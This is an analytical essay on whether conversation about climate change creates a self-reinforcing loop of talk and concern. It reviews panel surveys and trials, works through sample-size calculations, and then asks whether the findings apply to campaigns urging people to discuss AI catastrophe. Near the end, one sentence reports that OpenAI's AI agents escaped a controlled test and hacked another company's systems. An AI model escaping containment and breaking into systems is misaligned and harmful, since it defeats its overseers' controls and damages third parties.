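At 0.9 the loop would almost sustain itself. But nearly half of any extra talk would then last four years even without the loop, which seems unlikely for something as casual as dinner conversation. People's survey answers may be much more stable than the extra talk a campaign produces. Dana follows politics closely, and because her interest lasts, she reports talking a lot in every survey. A friend who talks more for one season because a campaign asked her to has no such interest to keep her going. Random errors in the answers have the opposite effect, making habits look less persistent than they are. A figure of 0.7 or 0.8 is therefore possible, in which case the loop would modestly help a campaign but still depend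 on it.

### From one person to the next

All of this concerns effects within one person. Goldberg and colleagues surveyed individuals, not their conversation partners, so their coefficients leave out most of how Ann's talk affects Ben and everything Ben then passes on to Carla.

That omission could matter a lot, because one person can influence several others. Suppose everyone has five people with whom they might discuss climate change, and 60% of any extra talk survives from one wave to the next. Talk would then grow by itself if one standard deviation more talk from one person raised the five others' talk by a total of more than 0.4 standard deviations at the next wave, or 0.08 each. With ten people, the threshold would be 0.04 each. Even if the effects added up to only 0.2, they would double the total effect of a push, from 2.5 to 5 times its initial size.

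No one knows whether the real effects are anywhere near that size. The calculation also ignores limits that would slow any spread. Friends tend to have the same friends, so much of the talk would reach people who had already heard it, and people who already talk often can't move up the scale. Many people also rarely discuss global warming, which leaves few chances for anything to spread. In November 2025, Leiserowitz and colleagues asked in more concrete terms than usual how often people discussed it, and 44% said never, 36% said a few times a year, and 20% said a few times a month or more.

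Some researchers already write as if concern were known to spread through conversation. In *Climate Change in the American Mind: Data, Tools, and Trends*, an overview of the national surveys, Ballew, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2019) claimed that the more people hear friends and family talk about their concerns, the more concern will spread through social networks. They supported this with a meta-analysis of 42 attempts to promote environmentally friendly behaviour, in which social influence worked best when opinion leaders passed on information. That is encouraging for organized campaigns that choose their messengers, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, and the meta-analysis covered effects on behaviour rather than concern.

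Measuring the spread would require data on both people in a conversation. The usual survey question, which asks how often people discuss climate change with family and friends, would be misleading. If Ann brings up climate change at dinner more often, Ben will truthfully report more discussion, even if he only nods and passes nothing on. Spread would show up as Ben later raising the subject with Carla when Ann isn't there.

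Researchers could survey everyone in a school or workplace at least three times, asking whom each person discusses climate change with, who usually raises it, and what they think scientists believe. They could then see whether, after one person starts discussing climate change more, that person's friends discuss it more with other people. But this could look like influence even if there is none, because people often choose friends like themselves (homophily) and friends may respond to the same news.

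A better design would prompt randomly chosen people to talk and then survey their friends who had not been prompted, but it would need a large sample. If one standard deviation of extra talk raises a friend's talk by 0.08 standard deviations, detecting the effect would take about 2,450 friends in each group, even if the prompt raised talk by a full standard deviation. If the prompt raised talk by 0.2 standard deviations, it would take about 61,000 in each group. Most studies could easily miss an effect large enough to make talk grow by itself.

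### When friends are doubters

The spread of views through conversation could also reduce acceptance of climate science. Suppose each conversation moves a person's estimate of scientific agreement a tenth of the way towards her friend's. Someone who thinks 70% of climate scientists agree will rise to 72% after talking to a friend who says 90%, and fall to 67% after talking to one who says 40%. More talk raises her estimate only if her friends' estimates are, on average, higher than hers.

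Talk could therefore lower perceived agreement among people who mostly talk to doubters. If that effect was −0.080 and perceived agreement still encouraged talk, the loop would dampen a push, reducing its total effect from 2.50 to about 2.38. The outcome would be worse if people who doubt the consensus also talked more as their doubts grew. Both effects would then be negative, so their product would be positive, and talk and doubt would reinforce each other.

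It is hard to say how many people are in that position. In the November 2025 survey, 40% of Americans said most or all of their friends shared their views on global warming, while 39% said only a few or none did. These answers don't show what the views were, so the 40% includes both worried people and doubters whose friends agree with them. The answers also cover friends in general, not just the ones people discuss climate change with.

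The average conversation may favour acceptance, because people who are alarmed about global warming talk about it far more than people who dismiss it. Talking with them could also correct people's tendency to underestimate how many Americans are worried about global warming. In November 2025, 61% of Americans guessed too low and only 7% guessed too high.

But the benefit would be uneven. Discussion among people who already agree tends to make their views more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. If this happens with climate change, more talk overall could increase concern in some groups and doubt in others while barely changing the average.

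According to the 2019 overview, talk about global warming rose among Democrats over the previous decade and fell among Republicans. Opposite loops in the two parties would produce this pattern, but party leaders and partisan media could have produced it without any loop. Goldberg and colleagues didn't address the possibility of opposite loops. They cited a 2015 paper by Hart, Feldman, Leiserowitz and Maibach on perceptions of hostile media, discussion and polarized opinion, but only for a point about fragmented media audiences. They reported one pair of effects for the whole country, though their data would let them estimate the effects separately by party.

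### The national record since 2008

If talk about climate change grew by itself, it should have grown by now. Leiserowitz and colleagues have asked the same question about such talk since November 2008. The table shows selected surveys, including the most recent, from May 2025 and April 2026. Most of the talk and worry figures are sums of two rounded percentages, so they may be off by a percentage point.

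| Survey | Talk at least occasionally | At least somewhat worried | Say most scientists think warming is happening | Hear about it in the media at least monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 40% | 62% | 46% | not asked |
| January 2010 | 35% | 48% | 33% | not asked |
| April 2013 | 32% | 51% | 42% | not asked |
| November 2013 | 26% | 53% | 42% | not asked |
| March 2015 | 26% | 52% | 40% | 40% |
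| December 2018 | 42% | 69% | 57% | 56% |
| April 2019 | 37% | 62% | 53% | 51% |
| March 2021 | 33% | 65% | 57% | 48% |
| September 2021 | 39% | 70% | 59% | 57% |
| May 2025 | 35% | 65% | 58% | 37% |
| April 2026 | 31% | 66% | 54% | 39% |

The share of Americans who talk about climate change has moved between about 26% and 42%, with no lasting upward trend. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, so small changes between surveys mean little, but the fall from 40% in 2008 to 31% in 2026 is too large to be chance. Over the same period, worry rose by 4 points and the share who know that most scientists think warming is happening rose by 8. Both increases are supposed to lead to more conversations.

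A runaway loop would have left a very different record. If it enlarged any departure from the usual level of talk by 10% every seven months, a departure of 2 percentage points in November 2008 would have grown to about 35 points by April 2026, unless the loop first ran out of people to affect. The record also doesn't look like that of a strong loop that reached its ceiling years ago, because talk would have stayed near its peak.

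Talk and perceived scientific agreement both increased from 2015 to 2021, which fits the loop better, but the loop would explain only part of the increase in talk. The average estimate of scientific agreement, calculated roughly from the published ranges, rose from about 64% in March 2015 to about 74% in September 2021. If the panel's coefficient is causal and 60% of extra talk survives between waves, a lasting rise of this size would eventually increase talk by about 0.09 of a step on the four-point scale. Talk actually increased by about 0.23 of a step, so on these assumptions more than half of the increase must have come from something else. March 2015 was also one of the lowest points in the series, so the rise looks larger than it would from most other starting points.

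### Could news and politics hide the loop?

A defender of the loop can reply that outside events move these figures and hide its effect. There is good evidence that outside events do move them. The share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least monthly had a correlation of 0.90 with the share who talked about it, across the thirteen surveys from March 2015 to September 2021 that asked about both. Adding the surveys of May 2025 and April 2026 lowers the correlation to 0.81.

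News coverage probably prompts some conversations, but these figures record what people remember hearing, not how much journalists published, and people who are discussing a subject may notice more stories about it. Worry also correlated with talk at 0.86 in the same thirteen surveys, so the figures can't show that coverage was the cause. Later changes are more informative, because high worry did not keep talk from falling once people were hearing less about the subject. Between September 2021 and April 2026, monthly exposure to media coverage fell by 18 points and talk by 8, while worry fell by only 4.

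Politics has clearly played a part as well. The 2019 overview attributes the drop in acceptance between 2008 and 2011 mainly to messages from political leaders during the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, rather than to the recession or cold weather. It suggests that the recession may have contributed to the drop in worry, though, because people who fear for their jobs worry less about other things.

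Maibach, one of the 2019 study's four authors, made a similar point about the 2024 presidential election. He told Planet Detroit (2025) that there was a lot going on and people had many kinds of worries. That explains a loss of attention better than a loss of concern. In the December 2024 survey he was discussing, 62% of respondents rarely or never talked about global warming. About 38% talked about it more often, and that share had fallen 7 points by April 2026.

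The party divide explains these recent changes less well, because it has been wide throughout. *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that in the decade or so that the Pew Research Center has asked whether the federal government should do more, Democrats and Republicans have always differed by at least 51 points. Discouragement may be a better explanation. The share of Democrats who think the United States and other countries won't do enough rose by 18 points in four years, to 69%, and people may see little point in discussing a problem they expect governments to neglect. Pew's figures don't show whether the discouraged Democrats are the ones who stopped talking.

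The defender's reply is right for a loop as weak as the 2019 estimates imply. If outside events raised talk by 10 points, the loop would add about half a point, which no survey of 1,000 people could detect. The national record therefore can't rule out such a loop, but its effect would be too small for a campaign to count on. A loop strong enough to grow by itself would be much harder to miss, because news and politics would have had to cancel its growth repeatedly for more than seventeen years. They could have done so more easily if talk was growing in some circles and shrinking in others, which national averages would not show.

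## What happens when researchers get people to talk?

*They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It*, a Johns Hopkins University study, asked 805 American adults in June 2021 whether they had discussed climate change with a friend or relative in the past month. The 37% who said yes described the conversation in their own words.

### What people say

They had talked most often about the weather. Of the 298 people who described a conversation, 24% mentioned gradual changes such as drought and shifting seasons, and 11% mentioned more frequent hurricanes, heat waves and other extremes. Another 13% had discussed things individuals can do, such as recycling. Only 4% mentioned policies, and one person mentioned writing to elected officials.

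The researchers sorted the answers into 19 categories, none of which concerns what climate scientists think. This fits poorly with the loop that Goldberg and colleagues proposed, in which conversation works by teaching people about scientific agreement. Someone who wrote that she had talked about the drought may also have mentioned scientists, and more than a fifth of the answers were too general to show what people had discussed. But if friends often told one another about the consensus, a few people would probably have said so. Talk about drought could still raise worry by making climate change seem closer to people's own lives, but the 2019 study did not test this.

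Some conversations spread doubt. About 6% of the people who had talked about climate change described it as exaggerated, politically motivated or not a real problem. The share was 16% among Republicans and 1% among Democrats, so a campaign that increased talk equally in both parties would probably spread more doubt among Republicans.

Of the people who had not talked, 31% said the subject just hadn't come up, which was the most common reason. Another 20% said they didn't worry about it or find it important. About 10% found it difficult to discuss, for example because they felt too uninformed or thought their friends didn't want to hear about it. A reminder might be enough for people who don't mind discussing the subject and never think to mention it, but it would do little for those who don't care.

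Ettinger, McGivern and colleagues tried such a reminder as students at Oxford and reported the results in *Breaking the climate spiral of silence* (2023). Before the United Nations climate conference of November 2021, they ran a campaign called Talk Climate Change. They asked people anywhere in the world to have a conversation about climate change and describe it on a website, which offered prompts and advice. They hoped for 26,000 conversations and received about 500, involving more than 1,000 people in 40 countries. The site had over 15,000 visits, about 30 for every conversation submitted.

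These conversations were more political than the ones in the American survey. Participants could label each conversation with up to five topics, and they chose education most often (90 times), followed by politics and activism. Weather came tenth (40 times). But people who report their conversations to a climate campaign are unlikely to be typical, and they chose their labels from a list. The campaign shows that some people will talk when asked, but it doesn't show that talking changed their views, because Ettinger and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's views before and after.

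### Willingness is easier to raise than talk

Many more people say they would talk about climate change than regularly do. In a survey reported in *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage*, 58% of respondents said they would talk to friends about it if someone trained them, while 23% discussed it with family and friends several times a month or more.

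Experiments have had mixed success in making people even more willing to talk about climate change. In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim did so by correcting beliefs about other people's views. A different Geiger, with Koehler and colleagues, tested a similar message on 3,653 adults in 11 countries in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025). People in every country underestimated how many of their fellow citizens accepted human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points (Indonesia) and 20.8 (Brazil). Correcting these estimates had little effect on people's willingness to express their own view, which rose by an estimated 0.05, with a 90% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true effect) of −0.02 to 0.11.

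Neither experiment shows whether anyone later had a conversation. The best evidence on that comes from a randomized trial, *Evaluation of online training to promote peer diffusion of climate change activism* (Dayton, Scherkoske and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited American adults online in August 2022 and assigned half to a short course on talking to friends and family about climate action, such as voting, donating or writing to politicians. Participants watched videos of two to three minutes, answered questions about them, received graphics and messages to share, and planned their next conversation. The other half took a course of the same length on encouraging people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. A month later, 622 people answered a second survey.

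People who took the climate course had 38% lower odds of saying that conversations were difficult to start than people in the control group (95% confidence interval 6% to 59%). But they were not significantly more likely to have talked to family or friends about climate action in the past month (*p* = 0.435) or to have taken such action themselves (*p* = 0.214).

The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on whether people talked. With about 311 people in each group, it could easily have missed a rise of 5 percentage points in the share who talked, but it would almost certainly have detected a rise of 20 points. A rough calculation from the published *p*-value suggests that the largest rise consistent with the result is about 11 points.

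The course may also have been forgettable, since only half of the people who took it could say which training they had received a month later. Both groups had also answered detailed questions about climate change beforehand, which may have prompted some conversations in the control group too.

*Predictors of Climate Change Activism Communication in Social Networks* (Latkin, Dayton and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same trial further. Across both groups, 70% of participants planned to have a conversation about climate action, but only 41% reported one a month later. In the climate group, those who planned to talk within a week had about three times the odds of doing so, compared with those who planned to wait longer. This may mean that a definite date helps, or that keen people choose early dates. One way to separate these explanations would be to ask a randomly chosen half of the participants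 to pick a day.

Stressing the social relevance of climate change may work better. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) compared 17 interventions among 7,624 people and found that this approach did most to motivate them to share news articles and petitions. However, sharing an article takes less effort than starting a conversation and may not lead to one.

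### When children bring the subject home

The strongest evidence that concern can pass from one person to another comes from schools. Lawson and colleagues (2019), in *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*, randomly assigned science teachers in coastal North Carolina to teach either a climate curriculum or their usual lessons. The climate curriculum, for pupils aged 10 to 14, had four classroom activities and a local project, and each pupil interviewed a parent about how the weather had changed. The researchers did not teach the parents themselves.

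Before and after the school year, children and parents answered questions that measured their concern on a scale from −8 to +8. Concern rose 2.05 points more among children who had the lessons than among children who did not. It rose 4.29 points more among parents of children who had the lessons than among parents in the control group, a difference of over a quarter of the scale. The analysis covered 292 parents from 238 families.

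Surprisingly, the parents changed twice as much as the children who took the lessons. Lawson and colleagues conclude that the children's growing concern fully explains the effect on parents. But in their model, parents in the curriculum group still gained 1.57 points more than control parents whose children's concern had changed by the same amount. If the conclusion were right, that gap should have been close to zero. The interview may have affected parents directly, or some parents may have given the answers they thought the school wanted.

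The randomization also weakened over time. Of the 26 teachers who signed up, five withdrew because of teaching time lost to Hurricane Matthew, four of them from the curriculum group. Fifteen stayed for both years. All fifteen taught the curriculum in the second year, so the families from that year had no randomized control group. About 43% of eligible households took part in the parent survey, and parents who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

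Lawson and colleagues also report the largest gains among conservative parents, fathers and parents of daughters. But in their tests of whether children had more influence in these groups, each of the three coefficients is less than twice its standard error, so the differences would not normally count as statistically significant. A campaign should be careful about targeting parents on this basis.

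Even with these problems, the study is important because it measured a change in people whom the researchers did not teach. It is weaker evidence about conversation itself. Parents' concern grew more in families that discussed climate change more often, by 0.4 points for each step on a five-step scale, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much families talked. In a separate survey of 182 families in the same region, Lawson and colleagues (2019) found that family discussion also predicted how much children did to limit climate change, so influence may pass from parents to children as well.

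### Friends who disagree

Parents have reasons to listen to their children that may not apply to other relatives. In *Disagreement Among Friends*, a draft paper from Northwestern University, McGrath (2025) tested conversations between friends or relatives who held opposite views on climate change. A climate advocacy organization and a network of universities helped her recruit the pairs. Once a week for four weeks, each pair read an extract from a popular book on climate change and discussed it by video. They followed a written guide, with instructions to agree on a shared goal at the start and work towards it together.

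Sixteen people completed the programme, half of them skeptics. They answered six questions on ten-point scales before it, just after it and three months later. Afterwards, answers to four of the six showed significantly more concern, mainly because the skeptics had moved closer to their partners' views. The largest change was in how high a priority people thought the president and Congress should give climate change, and it had not faded after three months. Willingness to change one's own lifestyle changed the least, and that small change had disappeared by then.

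The study had no control group, so we can't know how much the skeptics would have changed without the meetings. They had read four chapters about climate change, which might have persuaded them without any conversation. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the change, though it would have moved the advocates towards the middle too, and on most questions they stayed where they were. The skeptics had also agreed to spend several weeks discussing climate change with a friend who cared about it, which most skeptics would probably decline to do.

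The meetings may have gone well because each person sensed that "the other one wasn't trying to win", as McGrath told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research in *Can Conversations with Friends Bridge the Partisan Divide on Climate Change?* If so, a campaign that sends people to convert their relatives could get worse results than she did.

Earlier experiments that McGrath reviews support this caution. In one, by Santoro and Broockman, strangers from opposing parties disliked each other's party less after a video chat about their perfect day, but not after discussing why they supported their own party. In another, by Argyle and colleagues, people who disagreed about gun control used a chat tool that suggested more respectful wording. Their partners became more willing to respect opposing views, but policy views didn't shift.

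One skeptic also told McGrath that they and their partner had often discussed climate change outside the scheduled meetings. A feedback loop would produce extra conversations like these, but one remark in an interview is very weak evidence of a loop.

### Passing a request to a stranger

Page and Ruebeck built an online network to test one step of the spread from person to person. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized evaluations, describes the experiment in *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA*. The researchers gave 8,937 Democrats the chance to email Congress about climate change and randomly varied what would happen next.

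In the comparison group, 31% of people chose to send an email. This rose to 44% among people who knew that later participants would see their choice, but only after those participants had made their own. It was 47% among people who knew that later participants would see their choice before deciding, along with an invitation to do the same. So being seen accounted for 13 points of the 16-point increase, and the chance to influence somebody added only 3.

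Later participants who received an invitation were more likely to email Congress, and the effect was larger for Democrats than for Republicans. But the senders preferred to recruit from their own side. The chance to influence a Democrat made them 5 percentage points more likely to opt into sending an email, compared with 1.7 points for a Republican. If friends behave the same way, much of the extra talk from a campaign would go to people who already agree.

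This experiment was large and well controlled, but it used emails rather than conversations, and the participants knew each other only from a short profile. An invitation from a friend might be more persuasive, or it might be easier to ignore if the friend sends them often.

### The links still untested

None of these researchers tested the whole loop. The table shows which link each main study tested and what else its researchers would have needed to measure to test more of the loop.

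| Study | What the researchers changed | Link tested | What they did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climate of silence* | Beliefs about other people's views | From perceived support to willingness to talk | Actual conversations |
| Dayton and colleagues | Training in how to talk | From a prompt to talk | The views of friends and family |
| Lawson and colleagues | Children's lessons, including an interview with a parent | From a child's concern to a parent's | Whether parents then talked to other adults |
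| McGrath | Four guided meetings, with no control group | From talk to concern and policy views | What would have happened without the meetings |
| J-PAL | Whether people could invite a stranger to act | From one person's action to another's | Conversations, and whether recipients invited anyone else |

The table does not include the 2019 study's central link, between talking about climate change and how much scientific agreement people then perceive. Experiments with consensus messages have shown that people learn from a written statement, but have not tested whether they also learn from a friend.

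### How to run the missing trial

Researchers could test that link with an encouragement design, in which they randomly choose who receives a prompt to talk. They would have to compare everyone who received the prompt with everyone who did not, whether or not they talked. Comparing only those who talked would undo the randomization, because the most eager people are the most likely to follow the prompt.

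Suppose the prompt raises average talk by 0.2 standard deviations and average perceived agreement by 0.016. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of talk itself:

- effect of talk = 0.016 / 0.2 = 0.08

This works only if the prompt affects perceived agreement solely through conversation. A prompt like "tell your family that 97% of climate scientists agree" would fail, because people would learn the fact from the prompt itself. The control group should read the same material about climate change and answer the same questions, but be prompted to talk about something else. The prompt also must not make anyone talk less, as it might if people resent being told what to discuss. The result applies only to people who talk more because of the prompt, not to those who would have talked anyway or those who wouldn't talk even when prompted.

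Researchers would need to survey both the speaker and the friend, because the speaker's answers can't show whether her friend learned anything. The friend can also confirm whether the conversation took place, who raised the subject, and whether anyone mentioned scientists. Each participant should name a friend before the researchers assign the prompts. Otherwise people who receive the prompt might pick friends who are easier to talk to, and the two groups of friends would differ. Participants who know one another should be in the same group, so that those who receive the prompt don't pass it on to the control group.

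At least three survey waves are necessary. The first would record everyone's usual talk and beliefs before the prompt. The second, perhaps a month later, would show whether people had talked and whether they or their friends had changed their estimates of scientific agreement. The third, several months after that, would show whether those people were still talking more and whether the friends had begun raising the subject with others. A fourth wave would let researchers measure talk, then estimates of agreement, then talk again.

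Even then, continued talk would not prove a loop. People who start talking about climate change because of a prompt might continue out of habit, whatever they have learned about scientists' views. To test the return link in the same trial, researchers could add a second random assignment, giving half of each group an accurate statement of the scientific consensus. This would require no extra participants, because each person would take part in both experiments. However, anyone who already knows the consensus has less to learn from a friend, so researchers would have to check whether the prompt works differently for people who received the statement.

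### How many people it would take

The number of people depends on the size of the effect. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is:

- people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.08, the figure in the 2019 study, this gives:

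- 2 × 7.84 / 0.0064 = 2,450 per group, or 4,900 in total

But 0.08 is the effect of talking a full standard deviation more, so a trial of 4,900 people would be large enough only if the prompt got everyone to talk that much more. If it does so for only one person in five, the average effect falls to 0.016. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial would then need 25 times as many people, or 122,500.

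Asking participants about perceived agreement before the prompt as well as after it reduces the sample sizes needed. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the earlier one explains 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in the later one, so the trial needs only 51% as many people.

| Share of people the prompt moves | Average effect (standard deviations) | Total number of people | Total with a baseline measure |
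|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.080 | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| Two in five | 0.032 | 30,600 | 15,600 |
| One in five | 0.016 | 122,500 | 62,500 |
| One in ten | 0.008 | 490,000 | 250,000 |

One in five may be optimistic, because the course that Dayton and colleagues tested probably raised the share of people who talked by no more than about 11 points, which is close to the bottom row. These figures count only people who finish the trial. If 28% dropped out, as in the 2015 panel, researchers would have to recruit about 87,000 people for 62,500 to finish.

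For comparison, the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports an experiment that tested 17 ways of encouraging collective action on more than 30,000 Americans. A trial of that size could test a prompt that moved two people in five, if the researchers used the whole sample for one prompt instead of 17.

The numbers are similar for the friends if the speaker's talk affects them as strongly. Surveying several friends per speaker would help, but each additional friend adds less information because friends of the same person tend to resemble one another. If their answers have a correlation of 0.2, three friends provide about as much information as two unrelated people. Many friends will also ignore the survey, and the ones who reply may be the ones who enjoyed the conversation.

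A single experiment could not realistically detect the full feedback loop. The 2019 coefficients imply an effect of 0.008 standard deviations on further talk, and a trial would need 490,000 people to detect it even if everyone followed the prompt. If only one in five did, it would need about 12 million. Researchers would instead have to test each link separately and multiply the results.

It would help to find a stronger prompt first. Doubling the share of people who respond to the prompt cuts the necessary sample by three quarters, so a few small pilot studies could save a lot of money. Scheduled meetings like McGrath's are one candidate, since everyone who began her programme finished it. If four guided meetings changed people's views by 0.3 standard deviations compared with four meetings on another subject, a trial would need only about 350 people to detect the effect, or somewhat more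 to allow for similarities within pairs. Such a trial would be affordable now and would show whether careful, paid conversations change minds, though it wouldn't test the effect of casual remarks at dinner.

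## Does the evidence carry over to talk about AI catastrophe?

Several groups that campaign to prevent AI catastrophe already ask people to talk to friends and family about it, without evidence from a trial like this one.

### Who asks people to talk, and why

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the building of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *Take Action* describes starting conversations about the risk as its "primary call to action" for many readers. MIRI reasons that elected leaders respond to their constituents, so they are more likely to act on AI if more people demand it. In *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), MIRI also announced discussion questions and offered to support reading groups. The book of that name argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone.

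Other groups give similar advice. PauseAI's *Take action* tells supporters to talk to people in their lives, answer their questions "and get them to act". ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and the first step in its *How You Can Help* is to inform everyone, from friends and family to world leaders. Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* asks visitors to tell their family and friends that action is urgent. The institute's *Spread the word* makes the moral argument that everybody deserves a say because AI will affect everybody. The blog post *What to Do About AGI* calls talking to friends and family the simplest thing a person can do.

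None of these reasons depends on a feedback loop, and the advice pages of MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI don't cite the 2019 study or any other research on climate conversation. Campaigners who mention climate change use it as an analogy. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* suggests telling people that climate change also came from powerful technologies that nobody fully understood. In the forum post *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson argues that movements such as Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion made climate policy politically possible. That argument is about mass protest, which may work quite differently from a chat with a relative.

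Campaigners mostly offer their own experience as evidence. PauseAI writes in a guide for local organizers that personal contact generally works best to move people to action. But this advice is about recruiting volunteers, and people who might volunteer are easier to persuade to act than most.

MIRI isn't sure that private conversation is the best use of time, and notes that a podcast heard by hundreds of people may do more. If a podcast reaches 300 people and persuades one in fifty, it persuades six, while an hour with one friend can persuade at most one, unless the friend goes on to persuade others. The case for private conversation over broadcasting therefore depends partly on spread from person to person, the version of the loop with the least evidence. Some campaigners have already chosen to broadcast. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship for online creators,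 some of them former climate activists, who had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society.

### How worried people are

Many Americans are uneasy about AI, but how many depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Two other polls asked about the end of humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults.

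| Source | Date of poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% |
| The Straits Times | September 2026 | AI has a negative effect on society | 39% |
| Jain | May to June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| The Blaze | September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Blaze | September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |

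Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. In both the Pew and the Gallup surveys, only 9% chose the positive answer. People outside the United States worry too. According to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of people in the six countries that Politico polled saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

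People may not mean these answers quite literally. In the survey Jain describes, 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters, ranked other issues higher. Perhaps they think extinction is far off or that nobody can prevent it, or perhaps they had never considered the question until a pollster asked.

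This changes what talk would need to achieve. Climate campaigners hoped that conversation would make people accept and worry about a problem that many doubted. Many people already say they are worried about AI but give the issue little weight. Hearing a friend raise the subject might suggest to someone that it deserves attention, even if she learns no new facts, but none of these polls tests that.

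They also don't show how often people discuss AI's dangers. Without a regular survey question like the one on climate conversations, we can't tell whether there is an "AI silence" to break. Campaigners' accounts suggest there might be. PauseAI says that people avoid the subject for fear of ridicule, and Wilson was struck by how hard it was to persuade friends and family that the risks were more than science fiction. Geiger and Swim found a similar fear of looking foolish among people concerned about climate change.

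### Twelve months of change, then three years of little

If talk and worry about AI fed each other strongly, worry should have kept rising after something set it off. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share of adults who were more concerned than excited in each year:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
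| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A single jump followed by three flat years looks more like a response to an event than a self-reinforcing process. But the question would miss some growth, because someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is frightened now would give the same answer both times. The question is also about AI in daily life, not catastrophe. Among adults under 30, concern has kept rising, and 55% were more concerned than excited in 2026.

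Since 2023, concern that AI will end the human race has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about this, and 46% chose one of the two most concerned answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals by 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

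If liberals talk mainly to one another, a feedback loop mostly among them could produce this pattern. Signals from politicians could also produce it, as happened with climate change. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead. MIRI has warned that partisan entrenchment would be very bad for the cause, and that the way individuals talk about AI could affect whether it happens.

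The split isn't yet as wide as the one over climate change, and not every poll shows it. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on both the right and the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views on AI don't closely follow partisanship. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising* (2026), 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. A campaign that relied on friends to spread its message would do well to check which party's supporters were passing it on.

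### Does talking about AI make people worry?

Researchers would need at least a panel study like the 2019 one to see whether people worry more after talking about AI or talk more after worrying about it. The campaigners' advice pages don't cite such a study, and none of the polls above follows the same individuals over time. Pew could fairly easily start one, because everyone in its June 2026 survey belongs to its American Trends Panel, a standing group that it could question again.

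The closest experiment used written texts. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about a distant catastrophe distract people from problems AI is causing now. They showed various accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people, according to Neuroscience News. Texts about existential threats made people more afraid of those threats but no less concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, which still worried them more.

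This supports one step of a possible loop, since a friend who explains the danger might have the same effect as a text. But it doesn't show that people went on to talk about the danger, and a friend will probably explain superintelligence less clearly than a text that researchers wrote for an experiment.

### Why 2026 would be a bad year for a two-wave panel

If researchers had asked people how much they talked and worried about AI in June 2026 and again in late September, several news events would have occurred between the two surveys. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI company, publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's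 chief executive, then called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. In August 2015, between the waves of the climate panel, fewer than one in three Americans knew of the Pope's climate efforts. The news in 2026 could therefore have affected far more people's answers, and it was probably more likely to reach people who already talked about AI.

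Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could look like an effect of talk. Suppose that talking about AI has no effect on worry, but following the news raises it by 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose also that the panel divides into two equal halves, and that 50% of the half who seldom talk about AI followed the news, compared with 88% of the half who talk about it more (69% overall). Worry would then rise by 0.38 × 0.4, or about 0.15, standard deviations more in the talkative half. The two halves are two standard deviations of talk apart, so a cross-lagged model would estimate an effect of about 0.076, close to the 0.080 that Goldberg and colleagues found.

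An effect of 0.4 would be large for news coverage. With a smaller effect of 0.1, the false result would be about 0.02. But coverage could also make worried people talk more, which would create the other half of a loop.

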